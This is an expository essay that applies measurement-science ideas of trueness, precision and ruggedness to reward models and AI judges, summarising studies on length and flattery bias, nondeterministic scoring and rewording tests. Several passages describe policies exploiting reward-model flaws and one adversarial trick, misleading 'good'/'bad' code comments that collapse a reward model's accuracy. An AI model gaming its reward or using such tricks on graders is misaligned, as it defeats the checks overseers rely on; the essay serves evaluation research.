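When metrologists know an instrument's systematic error, they subtract it from the readings. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) stresses that the value they subtract is only an estimate, with its own uncertainty, and that it applies only under stated conditions. For instance, a micrometer calibrated on flat blocks is not calibrated for measuring balls. Using an instrument under new conditions requires new corrections, each of which adds uncertainty.

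In the invented example, the developer would subtract 0.2 for every doubling of length. An 800-word answer is four doublings longer than a 50-word one, so the correction between them is 0.8. If the slope has a standard uncertainty of 0.05, that correction has a standard uncertainty of 0.2, or a third of a grade. Comparing two answers of equal length requires no correction and adds no uncertainty. The larger danger is that the slope varies by subject. If it is 0.2 for medical advice but zero for code, the correction will wrongly mark the longest code answers down by 0.8 relative to the shortest.

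*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a published length correction tested on five reward models. Pooled over all prompts in a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. Pooling mixes the effect of length on answers to the same prompt, which matters for best-of-n selection, with differences between prompts, where the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary. Developers should therefore estimate the length effect within prompts.

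Fein and colleagues had more success by working inside the network. They found the direction in its internal activations that separated padded answers from concise ones, and removed the component along that direction before the network computed the reward. For the general requests, they estimated a new direction instead of reusing the one from the mathematics problems, much as a metrologist would recalibrate the micrometer for balls. The average size of the within-prompt correlation on those requests fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed on flattery, because they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm.

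Removing one interferent can also make another matter more. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for length. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed from its starting level. According to the researchers, hedging takes up words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already favour confident answers. Shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning, but in either case the penalty caused the drop in accuracy.

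They also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the bias to another property, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. The developer has to look at what a policy produces with the corrected reward, and measure the confidence and flattery of those responses as well as their length. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed.

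### Reference samples for reward

Laboratories prefer to test trueness on certified reference materials. The certified value must have a small enough uncertainty to reveal a bias that matters, and the material must behave like the samples the laboratory normally measures, a property clinical chemists call commutability. A manufacturer may freeze-dry blood serum to preserve it, and the processing may affect the results of some test methods. Two methods that agree on fresh blood from patients can then disagree on the reference serum, so the serum is a misleading standard for at least one of them.

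The same check would work for reward models. Suppose two reward models give average margins of 0.6 and 0.9 on ordinary pairs of answers that experts place one grade apart, but 0.6 and 0.3 on edited pairs that experts also place one grade apart. The relation between the models' margins has changed, so the edited pairs are not commutable, and a bias measured on them may not apply to ordinary answers.

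Tasks with checkable answers, such as sums, come closest to having a certified value. But that value covers only correctness, and a reward model that scores school mathematics accurately may still give a letter of complaint the wrong score.

Answers with planted errors allow a broader test. Planting an error resembles what chemists call spiking, in which a laboratory adds a known amount of analyte to a sample and calculates the recovery, the percentage of the added amount that the method finds. Suppose physicians agree that a particular dosing error makes an answer two grades worse. At 0.6 per grade, the reward should fall by 1.2. If it falls by only 0.3, the recovery is 25%, and the reward model clearly penalizes the error too little. A recovery of 100% would be less conclusive, because an error inserted by an editor may be easier to detect than one a policy makes by itself. Thompson and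 colleagues warn of a similar problem in chemistry, where a method may respond differently to added analyte and to analyte already present.

Unedited responses avoid that problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot responses. In each pair, one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the person preferred the shorter one. These pairs are probably more commutable than rewritten ones. But a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%, so a fair test of trueness would also need a matching set in which people preferred the longer response. Some of the original votes will also be careless, and selecting votes that went against length probably raises the proportion of careless ones.

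### Training a reward model to be selective

Developers can also try to build in selectivity from the start. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that does this without a list of interferents. A language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

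Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Two answers about tax law are equally useless to someone who asked about roses, so Crome trains the reward model to treat them as tied. The penalty for a tied pair is the average of the penalties that would apply if one answer or the other were labelled as better. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is 0, and rises to 1.13 when the margin is 2 in either direction.

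The unrelated question serves as the chemist's blank. Both answers have almost no relevant quality, so any margin between them must come from something else. Developers could use such pairs to measure interference, for instance by plotting the margin against the difference in length, as well as to train it away. As with a chemical blank, the result might not fully apply to ordinary answers, since a reward model could favour length only in answers that address the question.

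With Gemma 2 9B as the base, a scalar reward model trained with Crome scored 85.5% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training and 83.5% for an earlier method, RRM. Most of the advantage over RRM came from safety questions, where the score rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. On the subset of difficult conversations, Crome scored 65.8% and RRM 69.2%. Crome scored lower than RRM on this subset in three of the six main comparisons.

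In a best-of-32 test, GPT-4 preferred the Crome model's choice of answer in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's in 22%, with the rest tied. That result is hard to interpret because GPT-4 may share the biases Crome is meant to remove. Crome also relies on a language model to define quality. If that model listed an authoritative tone among the qualities, Crome would train the reward model to respond more strongly to that tone.

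### Taste and tact

Arithmetic and drug doses have reference values, but a letter of condolence does not. No institute can certify that one letter is 2.5 grades more tactful than another, and experts who try to grade the letters will disagree. Without an accepted reference value, a developer can't establish trueness as chemists define it.

Part of selectivity is still testable without knowing a response's true quality, because measuring interference requires only a change that shouldn't affect quality. An invented citation doesn't make a condolence letter more tactful, so if adding one raises the score, the reward model is responding to something other than tact.

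A developer can also choose a measurand that can be determined from people's choices, such as the share of recently bereaved readers who would rather receive letter A than letter B. The measurand affects what counts as an interferent. A reward model that favours flattery exactly as much as the readers do is unbiased as a measure of what they would choose, but it may be biased as a measure of what would help them most.

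These tests can expose a bias but cannot prove that none exists. Thompson and colleagues say that the same is true of imperfect reference materials in chemistry, where a significant bias on any material is a reason to investigate, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the bias is zero. A developer might show that a reward model for condolence letters ignores padding and invented citations without knowing whether it can recognise tact.

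## Repeatability, intermediate precision and reproducibility

Precision concerns how widely individual scores spread, while trueness concerns their average. The spread depends on what changes between measurements. A chemist who analyses the same fish twice in ten minutes will usually get closer results than two laboratories that analyse it a month apart.

### Three levels of precision

The usual reference is ISO 5725, a standard in several parts. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines precision as how closely independent results agree under stated conditions, and normally expresses it as a standard deviation.

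Under repeatability conditions, one operator repeats the measurement in the same place, on the same equipment, within a short time. For a reward model, this means sending the same prompt and response to the same saved model on the same server, a few minutes apart.

Intermediate precision describes how closely results agree within one laboratory when conditions change, such as the day, operator, calibration or batch of reagent. For a reward model developer, the equivalent changes are a different day, a busier server, a new random seed in training, or a new batch of annotators. A figure for intermediate precision means little without a list of what varied.

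Reproducibility conditions involve different facilities, operators and equipment. To test a reward model's reproducibility, a second organisation would build another model from the same written specification, using its own raters, code and hardware, and both models would score the same responses.

In chemical analysis, the standard deviation under intermediate conditions may be two or three times that under repeatability conditions, according to ISO's part on intermediate precision. In a trial of copper ore with 35 laboratories, the ratio was 1.5 for measurements made at different times. The ratio for reward models could be quite different, because chemistry has no close counterpart to a random seed.

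The standard covers only methods that give a single number on a continuous scale, such as scalar reward models. This excludes judges that output "A", "B" or "tie". Researchers usually describe the precision of these judges with an agreement coefficient, which corrects for matches expected by chance.

### The additive model

In the standard's basic model, each result is a sum of three terms:

y = m + B + e

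Here m is the general mean for the item, B is the laboratory's departure from that mean, and e is the random error under repeatability conditions. If B and e are independent, their variances add up to the reproducibility variance. A developer who also wants to estimate intermediate precision can split B into a part for the organisation and a part for each retraining within it. The variances of these terms are called variance components.

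Any bias that all laboratories share is part of m. B is defined relative to the overall mean, not the true value, so a precision study cannot detect a shared bias, however many laboratories take part.

Because the zero of raw rewards is arbitrary, y should be a response's margin over a fixed reference response to the same prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that repeated calls to one saved model give such a margin with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that retraining with new seeds adds a standard deviation of 0.30. The variances are 0.01 and 0.09, which sum to 0.10, so the intermediate precision is √0.10, or 0.316. If the developer averages n scorings from each of p retrained models, the standard error of the mean is

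√(0.09/p + 0.01/(p × n))

Ten scorings can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| Retrained models | Scorings from each | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 |

Thompson and colleagues give laboratories the same advice about spreading measurements over days. When day-to-day variation is substantial, two measurements on each of five days give a better estimate of intermediate precision than five measurements on each of two days. One measurement on each of ten days is better still, but provides no information about repeatability.

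To separate the components, the developer starts with the variance of the five models' averages, which should be about 0.095. This includes half the repeatability variance, or 0.005, because each average comes from two scorings. Subtracting it leaves 0.09 as the variance due to retraining.

This estimate is uncertain. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five models. A developer who has retrained only once has two models, and the interval then runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, so the developer knows almost nothing about the spread between retrainings.

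One pair of responses is also too few. ISO notes that B can differ between levels of the quantity being measured, and retrained reward models might agree about poems but not about code. The developer should repeat the experiment on a sample of pairs from the intended use.

### A score that never changes

On an idle machine with fixed software, a scalar reward model may return the same number every time, so its repeatability standard deviation is zero. In the example, however, removing all the repeatability error only reduces the intermediate precision standard deviation from 0.316 to 0.300.

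Estimating a method's precision requires independent results, and ten identical outputs from a deterministic program count as only one. For someone who uses only a single saved reward model, the difference between its scores and the average scores of models trained with other seeds is a constant error that they can't distinguish from bias.

A developer can make a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On a set of chatbot conversations, the judges' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

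The researchers also had the judges check summaries for factual consistency, with and without random sampling. Turning sampling off makes the output repeat, but the repeated output was only about as accurate as a single sampled run. The three judges' accuracy was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2% without sampling, against an average of 59.1%, 69.8% and 79.4% for single runs with it. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised accuracy to 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%. With sampling off, the developer also can't see how easily the verdict could have been different.

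### A judge that failed its precision tests

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, report two campaigns that tested a language model's precision against pass marks set in advance. They wanted to study whether a model can tell from part of a worked solution if the final answer will be right. The model had to pass the precision tests first, and it failed in both campaigns. There were 52,988 request attempts across the campaigns, but the main results rest on much smaller samples of 31 groups of solutions in one case and 100 repeated requests in the other.

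In the first campaign, the model read an arithmetic problem and part of a solution, and gave the probability that the solution would end in the correct answer. Each problem had four solutions. The researchers repeated a tenth of the measurements during the same run. The median change in probability was 0.007, within the limit of 0.03. But when they ranked the four solutions by probability, the median rank correlation between the original and the repeat was 0.400, below the required 0.90.

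The rankings could change even though the probabilities were stable because many solutions were almost tied. In a typical group, the two closest solutions differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 20 million times less than the typical change when a measurement was repeated. In about 84% of problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so there was little to rank. More sampling would not have made the test pass. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design with up to 500 samples per measurement, or 748,000 calls, and it did not pass in any of 500 simulations.

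In the second campaign, a judge ranked ten solutions at a time. The researchers repeated 100 requests, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. The judge returned the same ranking for 78 of them, short of the 99 required to pass. The technical record showed no sign of a fault. Every request received a valid reply, and the provider reported the same model name each time.

Agreement was much higher by other measures. The judge put the same solution first in 95 of the 100 repeats, which would be the relevant figure for best-of-n selection, and kept the order of 98.6% of all pairs. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and a single swap breaks an exact match. Zhu and Zhang kept to the exact match because they had chosen it beforehand, but they recommend setting the pass mark on whichever measure the later use depends on.

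### Another day, another provider, a private server

A follow-up to the next-day test, which resembles a test of intermediate precision, showed that the instability was already present within a day. Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between batches sent on the same day and 80.0% between batches sent on different days. A five-day replication gave 81.5% and 81.0%. The variance component for the day was too small to detect, so the instability was a failure of repeatability. On the least stable of the five days, however, batches agreed with each other only 78.0% of the time.

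They then tested models from four providers. Median same-day agreement was 87.9% for DeepSeek, 85.0% for OpenAI, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral, and waiting a day again made almost no difference. Some providers return a code that identifies the server's configuration, but an unchanged code does not guarantee the same rankings. DeepSeek's code stayed the same throughout the test, yet about one ranking in eight changed.

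A likely cause is that servers process several customers' requests together. The number of requests in a batch can affect the order of the arithmetic, and therefore its rounding. To test this, the researchers ran an open-weight judge on their own server with software designed to give the same output whatever the batch size. Agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89.3% with eight other streams of requests running. These figures exclude malformed rankings. Counting those as disagreements lowers agreement to 92.8% and 83.0%.

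Load alone can therefore cause as much instability as the shared services showed, but the experiment used one model on one server, so it does not prove that load was the cause elsewhere. Load also blurs the line between repeatability and intermediate precision. A developer with a private server can hold the load constant and study its effect separately, but a customer of a shared service cannot control it, so changes in load become part of the repeatability error.

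Scalar reward models are subject to the same rounding when they run on a busy server. The effect is probably smaller because they output one number rather than a text, where one changed word can alter the rest. It would matter mainly when two responses have nearly equal scores.

In a final follow-up, Zhu and Zhang gave the judge one correct solution and nine with planted errors. The judge ranked the correct solution above a flawed one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. The type of error mattered more than its size, and for the largest errors of one type, the judge ranked the correct solution higher in only 33% of comparisons. A judge could have this weakness even if it were perfectly repeatable.

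### Rules for testing precision

Zhu and Zhang draw eight rules from the two failures:

1. Fix the exact version of the model, then measure its stability under a realistic load.
2. Measure the noise and the gaps between items in a pilot, simulate whether a proposed pass mark would separate good instruments from bad ones, and only then adopt it.
3. Test rankings only on items whose gaps are large enough for the instrument to resolve.
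4. Prefer continuous scores with a stated tolerance to exact matches.
5. If a result will combine several calls, decide beforehand how many and how to combine them, and keep every call.
6. Choose test items that really differ in quality.
7. Report the state of the instrument against a fixed checklist.
8. Make the testing software refuse any input it cannot interpret.

Following the second rule would have saved most of the work, because a pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of the total, would have shown that neither pass mark was achievable. Following the fifth can make a strict test passable. In a simulation based on the same-day results, two combined rankings were identical 94% of the time when each came from three calls, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. The simulation assumes that the judge has a stable underlying order, which may not be true when solutions are nearly tied.

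The researchers stress that their task was close to a worst case, because their own design had produced the near-ties. A judge that compares clearly different answers may perform much better, so the correlation of 0.400 is weak evidence about judges in general. They conclude that a developer who has not measured the gaps does not know whether the judge faces near-ties or clear differences. Best-of-n selection may be closer to the worst case than most uses, because all the answers come from the same policy and can be very similar.

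### Changing the judge or its version

A larger design shows how much is missing from repeatability alone. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Because every judge scored every essay, the variance separates into components:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total variance |
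|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 29 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 117 | 56.7% |
| Judge's general severity | 64 | 16.7% |
| Judge's severity on particular topics | 16 | 1.0% |
| Judge's severity on particular essays | 59 | 14.3% |
| Repetition by the same judge | 43 | 7.8% |

When the same judge scores a given essay repeatedly, the standard deviation is 43 points. When the judge may also change, it rises to 98 points, which combines the last four components. Averaging three scores from one judge reduces the 98 only to 92, while averaging single scores from five different judges would reduce it to 44. The 12 judges are different models, so they are more like 12 methods than 12 laboratories following one method, and 98 points probably overstates the spread between careful copies of the same judge.

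Even the repeatability figure depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Sunkavalli found that temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance on repetition, depending on the judge.

Averaging over judges would not remove a bias they share. Eleven of the 12 judges scored lower than the human reference, and the panel's average was 88 points below it. The human scores came from essay-correction websites, with no record of who gave them, so the 88-point gap is uncertain.

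In all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, severity changed by more than chance would explain. The average score rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. The change was −19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, +125 between two Amazon Nova models and −71 between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Amazon's platform hosted all the judges, so changes in the serving software may have contributed.

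The direction of the shift varied even within one family, so a developer could not have predicted the next shift from the last. The usual check, correlation with human scores, would not have revealed the differences in severity. The correlations for all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56, although the most severe judge was 219 points below the most lenient. For most purposes, a new version of a judge is a new instrument. If a provider can replace the judge without notice, the variation this causes is also part of the intermediate precision of any scores that a developer compares over time.

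### Rebuilding a reward model

The evidence above comes from judges. In an early study of reward models, published in 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained several on the same preference data with different random seeds. The models performed similarly on responses like those in the training data, but could give very different rewards once a policy had been optimised against one of them. The spread between seeds therefore depends on the responses being scored, and measuring it on ordinary text may greatly underestimate the spread on text from an optimised policy.

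Combining reward models whose base models had different pretraining seeds worked better than combining models that differed only in their preference training. Repeating only the preference training takes less compute, but it leaves out part of the variation. Some errors appeared in every reward model, and combining the models didn't remove them. These errors belong to m in the additive model.

Later studies have varied more than the seed. Christian and colleagues, for example, changed the base model and kept the preference data fixed. Fein and colleagues came closest to a comparison between laboratories when they found opposite length biases among five reward models. But those models had different data, base models and training recipes, so the result doesn't show how much two teams would disagree if they followed the same specification.

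The standard's basic experiment is for procedures that are already standardised and regularly used in several laboratories (ISO, 2019). A reward model built from one company's private instructions doesn't meet that condition. To run the experiment, a developer would first have to write a specification complete enough for outsiders to follow, covering the raters, their instructions, the base model and the training procedure.

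Each participating organisation could then recruit two batches of annotators, train two reward models with different seeds on each batch, and have every model score the test responses twice. Each organisation's four models would produce eight scores per response, making it possible to separate the effects of the organisation, the annotators, the seed and repetition. ISO acknowledges that full designs can demand too much of participants, and describes versions that need fewer measurements.

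A developer working alone can still carry out one organisation's full share of the experiment. The component for differences between organisations would remain unknown, and a validation report should list it as unknown, because leaving it out would treat it as zero.

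## Ruggedness: harmless changes that move the score

Precision studies show how much results vary, but seldom which detail of the procedure is responsible. To find out, a laboratory runs a ruggedness test, making small changes to the procedure and checking whether they affect the result. Thompson and colleagues define ruggedness as resistance to such minor departures from the written method. No combination of settings that the protocol permits should change the result enough to matter.

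For a reward model, harmless changes are those that preserve meaning. Examples are paraphrasing, changing the layout, switching from American to British spelling, swapping the order in which a judge reads two answers, and changing the number of bits used in the arithmetic. Another is changing the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the response begins. A chemist would class some of these as changes to the sample rather than the method, but in every case the developer wants the score to depend on the content of the response. Changes that add something to the response, such as padding or flattery, fall under selectivity.

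### Neighbouring terms

"Robustness" is usually a synonym for "ruggedness", and *Guidance for Robustness/Ruggedness Tests in Method Validation* (Vander Heyden, Nijhuis and colleagues, 2006) uses the two words interchangeably. But in machine learning, "robustness" also covers deliberate attacks and unfamiliar data, so "ruggedness" is clearer here.

Some pharmaceutical texts have used "ruggedness" differently. The United States Pharmacopeia defined it as the reproducibility of results across different laboratories, analysts, instruments and days. LCGC Europe's *Robustness Tests* (2006) notes that this is intermediate precision or reproducibility. A ruggedness test instead estimates the effect of each named factor separately, so the developer learns which factors to control. Vander Heyden and colleagues choose factor settings that slightly exceed the variation they expect when a method moves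 to another laboratory.

Adversarial testing searches for inputs that fool one particular model, often by trying many and keeping the worst. A failure found this way proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how much ordinary variation moves the score. A ruggedness test estimates that, using changes the developer chose without looking at how the model reacts to them.

### Seven factors in eight runs

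Changing several factors at once is more efficient than changing one at a time, and the statistician W. J. Youden described an experiment that tests seven factors this way in eight runs. The standards body ASTM gives a similar eight-run layout, one of the Plackett-Burman designs, in its *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2021, reapproved 2026).

Suppose a judge reads two answers to a medical question and gives each a score. One of them is a reference answer that never changes, and the result of each run is the other answer's margin over it. The developer picks seven factors with two settings each:

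| Factor | Usual setting (−) | Changed setting (+) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Wording of the question | Original | Paraphrase |
| B. Formatting of the answer | Plain text | Key terms in bold |
| C. Spelling in the answer | American | British |
| D. Chat template | Current version | Previous version |
| E. Position of the answer | First | Second |
| F. Blank lines between paragraphs | One | Two |
| G. Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit |

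The developer then scores the answer under eight combinations, in random order. The margins are invented:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | 1.35 |
| 2 | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | 1.33 |
| 3 | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | 1.05 |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | 1.05 |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | 1.39 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | 0.95 |
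| 7 | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | 1.53 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 0.95 |

The effect of a factor is the mean of the four results at its changed setting minus the mean of the four at its usual setting. For formatting, runs 1, 2, 5 and 7 average 1.40 and the other four average 1.00, so bold type adds 0.40. The other factors cancel out of this comparison because each is at its changed setting in two of the four runs in each group. Their effects lie between −0.06 and +0.08.

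Whether 0.40 is more than noise depends on s, the standard deviation of repeated results under unchanged conditions. A mean of four results has a variance of s²/4, and the variances of two independent means add up when one is subtracted from the other:

standard error of an effect = √(s²/4 + s²/4) = s/√2

The usual practice is to flag an effect larger than two standard errors, or about 1.4 s. If s is 0.10, the standard error is 0.07 and the threshold is 0.14, so only formatting is flagged. Changing one factor at a time would also take eight runs, but each effect would then be the difference between two single results, with a standard error of 0.14. Matching the precision of Youden's design would take 32 runs.

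With seven effects to check, noise alone has about a 28% chance of flagging at least one. Underestimating s raises that chance. LCGC Europe warns that chemists who estimate s from quick repeats flag many effects of no practical importance, and recommends repeats under intermediate precision conditions instead. For a saved reward model, those conditions would not include retraining, because all eight runs use the same model.

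### When two factors interact

Eight runs cannot separate a factor's own effect from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. In this design, the formatting column is the product of the template and position columns with every sign reversed. Suppose bold type does nothing, but moving the answer from first to second place raises its margin by 0.4 under the current template and lowers it by 0.4 under the previous one. The effects of template and position then both average out to zero, and the table still shows a formatting effect of 0.4.

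ASTM's remedy is a foldover, eight more runs with every setting reversed. Averaging the two estimates of each factor's effect removes the interactions between pairs of factors. In the standard's example, on measuring the pH of dilute acid, a deeper electrode seemed to raise the reading by 0.027 in the first runs and lower it by 0.016 in the reversed runs, an average increase of 0.006. The apparent effect of depth probably came from an interaction between two added salts.

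Chemists accept such complications because each run takes time and materials. Scoring text takes little compute, so a developer can run all 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which separates every interaction. For 500 pairs of answers, that means 64,000 margins, which a scalar reward model can probably compute in a few hours on one graphics processor. Youden's shortcut is unnecessary in that case, though it may still be worth using with an expensive judge.

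Versions of the text that someone has checked are scarce. Vander Heyden and colleagues warn that when a factor is a category, such as the make of a chromatography column, a finding of no effect applies only to the makes the laboratory tried. Paraphrasing is a factor of this kind. A model may give one paraphrase the same score as the original and the next a different score, and repeating the first paraphrase in 64 combinations of changes won't reveal that.

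### When a model has no noise

If a scalar reward model always returns the same number for the same input, s is zero and so is the threshold for flagging an effect, which means that any effect, however small, counts as significant. Rounding alone can produce such effects. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) measured the difference between the results of processing an input alone and in a batch of 16, and found a standard deviation of about 0.001 in a common 16-bit format.

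Developers have to judge score changes against a tolerance instead of a significance test. Thompson and colleagues call a change meaningful if it would take the method outside the uncertainty agreed for its use, and ASTM allows a method to count as rugged when an effect is statistically significant but unimportant in practice. A developer might set the tolerance at a score change of 0.2, which would move the predicted preference between two equally scored answers from 50% to 55%.

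The number format may matter much more for a judge that reasons at length before giving a verdict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of up to 8.4 percentage points across hardware and batching settings.

Testing a reward model requires statistics even if the model has no noise, because the same change can affect each pair of answers differently. If bold type adds 0.4 to half of the margins and subtracts 0.4 from the rest, the average effect is zero, yet every pair is outside the tolerance. The share of pairs outside the tolerance is therefore more informative than the average effect.

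### What rewording does to reward models

The broadest test on reward models is by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*. They applied 28 transformations to questions from RewardBench and checked whether reward models still preferred the better answer. Some transformations followed fixed templates, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitated natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest were specific to code, mathematics or safety. The researchers tested ten of the leading models of December 2024, seven of them scalar and three generative. These are the results for three of the scalar models:

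| Change | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 89% → 89% | 92% → 91% | 85% → 82% |
| Paraphrase | 88% → 80% | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 88% → 82% | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 88% → 53% | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 94% → 95% | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% |

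Chance is 50%, so look-alike letters, which a human reader cannot tell from the originals, removed most of these models' accuracy above chance. The format of RewardBench's mathematics questions explains the last row. The correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under a heading. Both Skywork models had apparently come to rely partly on the box, and InternLM2 had not.

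Some of the 28 changes are far from ordinary variation. The typing errors affect 30% of words, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would score a message with two typos. In the harshest test, one model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10% when the researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of faulty code, but misleading comments like these are closer to an attack than to a harmless change.

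The scalar reward model that was most accurate on the original questions lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations, so a ruggedness test might have led a developer who chose by benchmark score alone to pick a different one.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual preferences change. If it falls from 90% to 88%, the model may have changed its preference on anywhere from 2% to 22% of pairs. At the upper end, 12% go from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested vision-language models that reward robots, also treats accuracy and stability as separate properties. A model can be accurate on average and still change its judgement when someone rephrases the instruction. In its tests, models trained specifically to give rewards were much more stable than general-purpose ones.

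*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added a tolerance, set by the user, for how far a change may lower a reward model's predicted probability of preferring the better answer. It calculated these probabilities from margins and tested ten kinds of change. A model failed only if the drop was statistically significant and larger than the tolerance. On chat questions, 21 of 26 models failed. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the answers did more harm than stray links or typing errors in the prompt.

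They also trained policies with ten of the reward models, once on clean text and once on altered text. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more the altered text hurt its policy, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The researchers chose five low-risk and five high-risk models, which probably strengthens the correlation. Their test also detects only drops. One Skywork model became clearly more confident when the answers had Markdown formatting. The audit counts this in the model's favour, although it is as much a lack of ruggedness as a drop would be.

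Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, released software that generates and runs such tests for judges. They tried it on four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that layout generally mattered more than wording. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the judges averaged 72% on paraphrased responses and between 50% and 62% on responses with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. On FORTRESS, another safety benchmark, paraphrasing lowered scores more than layout changes did.

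These scores measure agreement with the expected label, not with the judge's own verdict before the change, so they include mistakes the judge would have made anyway. A fairer baseline is agreement on unaltered copies, which was 68% on HarmBench, so layout may have lowered scores there by 7 to 18 points. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, agreement was 38% on unaltered copies and 35%, 40% and 53% under the three layout changes, so there is no sign that layout did harm. Each test had about ten items, so one item moves a judge's score by roughly 10 points. The study gives good reason to test layout, but it is weak evidence of how much layout matters.

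### Controlling a factor or training it away

A chemist who finds that temperature affects a measurement usually specifies it more tightly. A developer can do the same by using a single chat template, removing bold type before scoring, or having a judge read each pair in both orders and averaging the results. This works for anything the developer controls, but nobody can prescribe the wording of text from users and policies.

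Wu and colleagues therefore changed the training. They had a language model paraphrase every response in a set of rated answers, and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = (r − label)² + 10 × (r − r′)²

Here r is the score of the original response and r′ the score of its paraphrase. A difference of 0.3 between them adds 0.9 to the loss. On difficult conversations, training with this added loss reduced the average fall in accuracy under the transformations from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples instead reduced it only to 12.9.

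The benefit extended to changes that the model had never seen in training, such as typing errors. Oddly, it hardly extended to paraphrases of the difficult conversations, where the fall shrank only from 6.6 points to 6.4. Accuracy on the original difficult conversations dropped from 70.6% to 66.4%, although accuracy on the transformed ones rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the transformed versions.

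A reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly rugged but useless, so a developer has to check accuracy too. Wu and colleagues also compared the two reward models in use, for instance by having each pick the best of 64 answers. Answers picked by the more rugged model, or written by a language model trained with it, won up to 59% of comparisons. The language model that wrote the paraphrases also judged these comparisons, so human raters might give a different figure.

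### Do rewordings really keep the meaning?

The main objection to these tests is that few rewordings are harmless. Paraphrasing a poem changes the poem, and a good reward model should give an answer a lower score if it is full of typing errors. Automatic rewriting also makes mistakes. One of Wu and colleagues' transformations converts text to speech and back, and in their illustration it turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark".

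They acknowledge that exact equivalence is hard to achieve. They therefore alter both responses in a pair and look only at which one the model prefers, since any loss of style should affect both about equally. This is reasonable, but it makes the test less like actual use. In best-of-n selection, one answer may have bold type and another none, and the effect of bold type, which would cancel if both had it, then helps decide the winner.

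The objection is weak for changes to the procedure. Changing the number format or the order of the answers cannot alter what a response means, and neither can renaming the variables in a program that still passes its tests. A developer can apply the tolerance directly to these changes.

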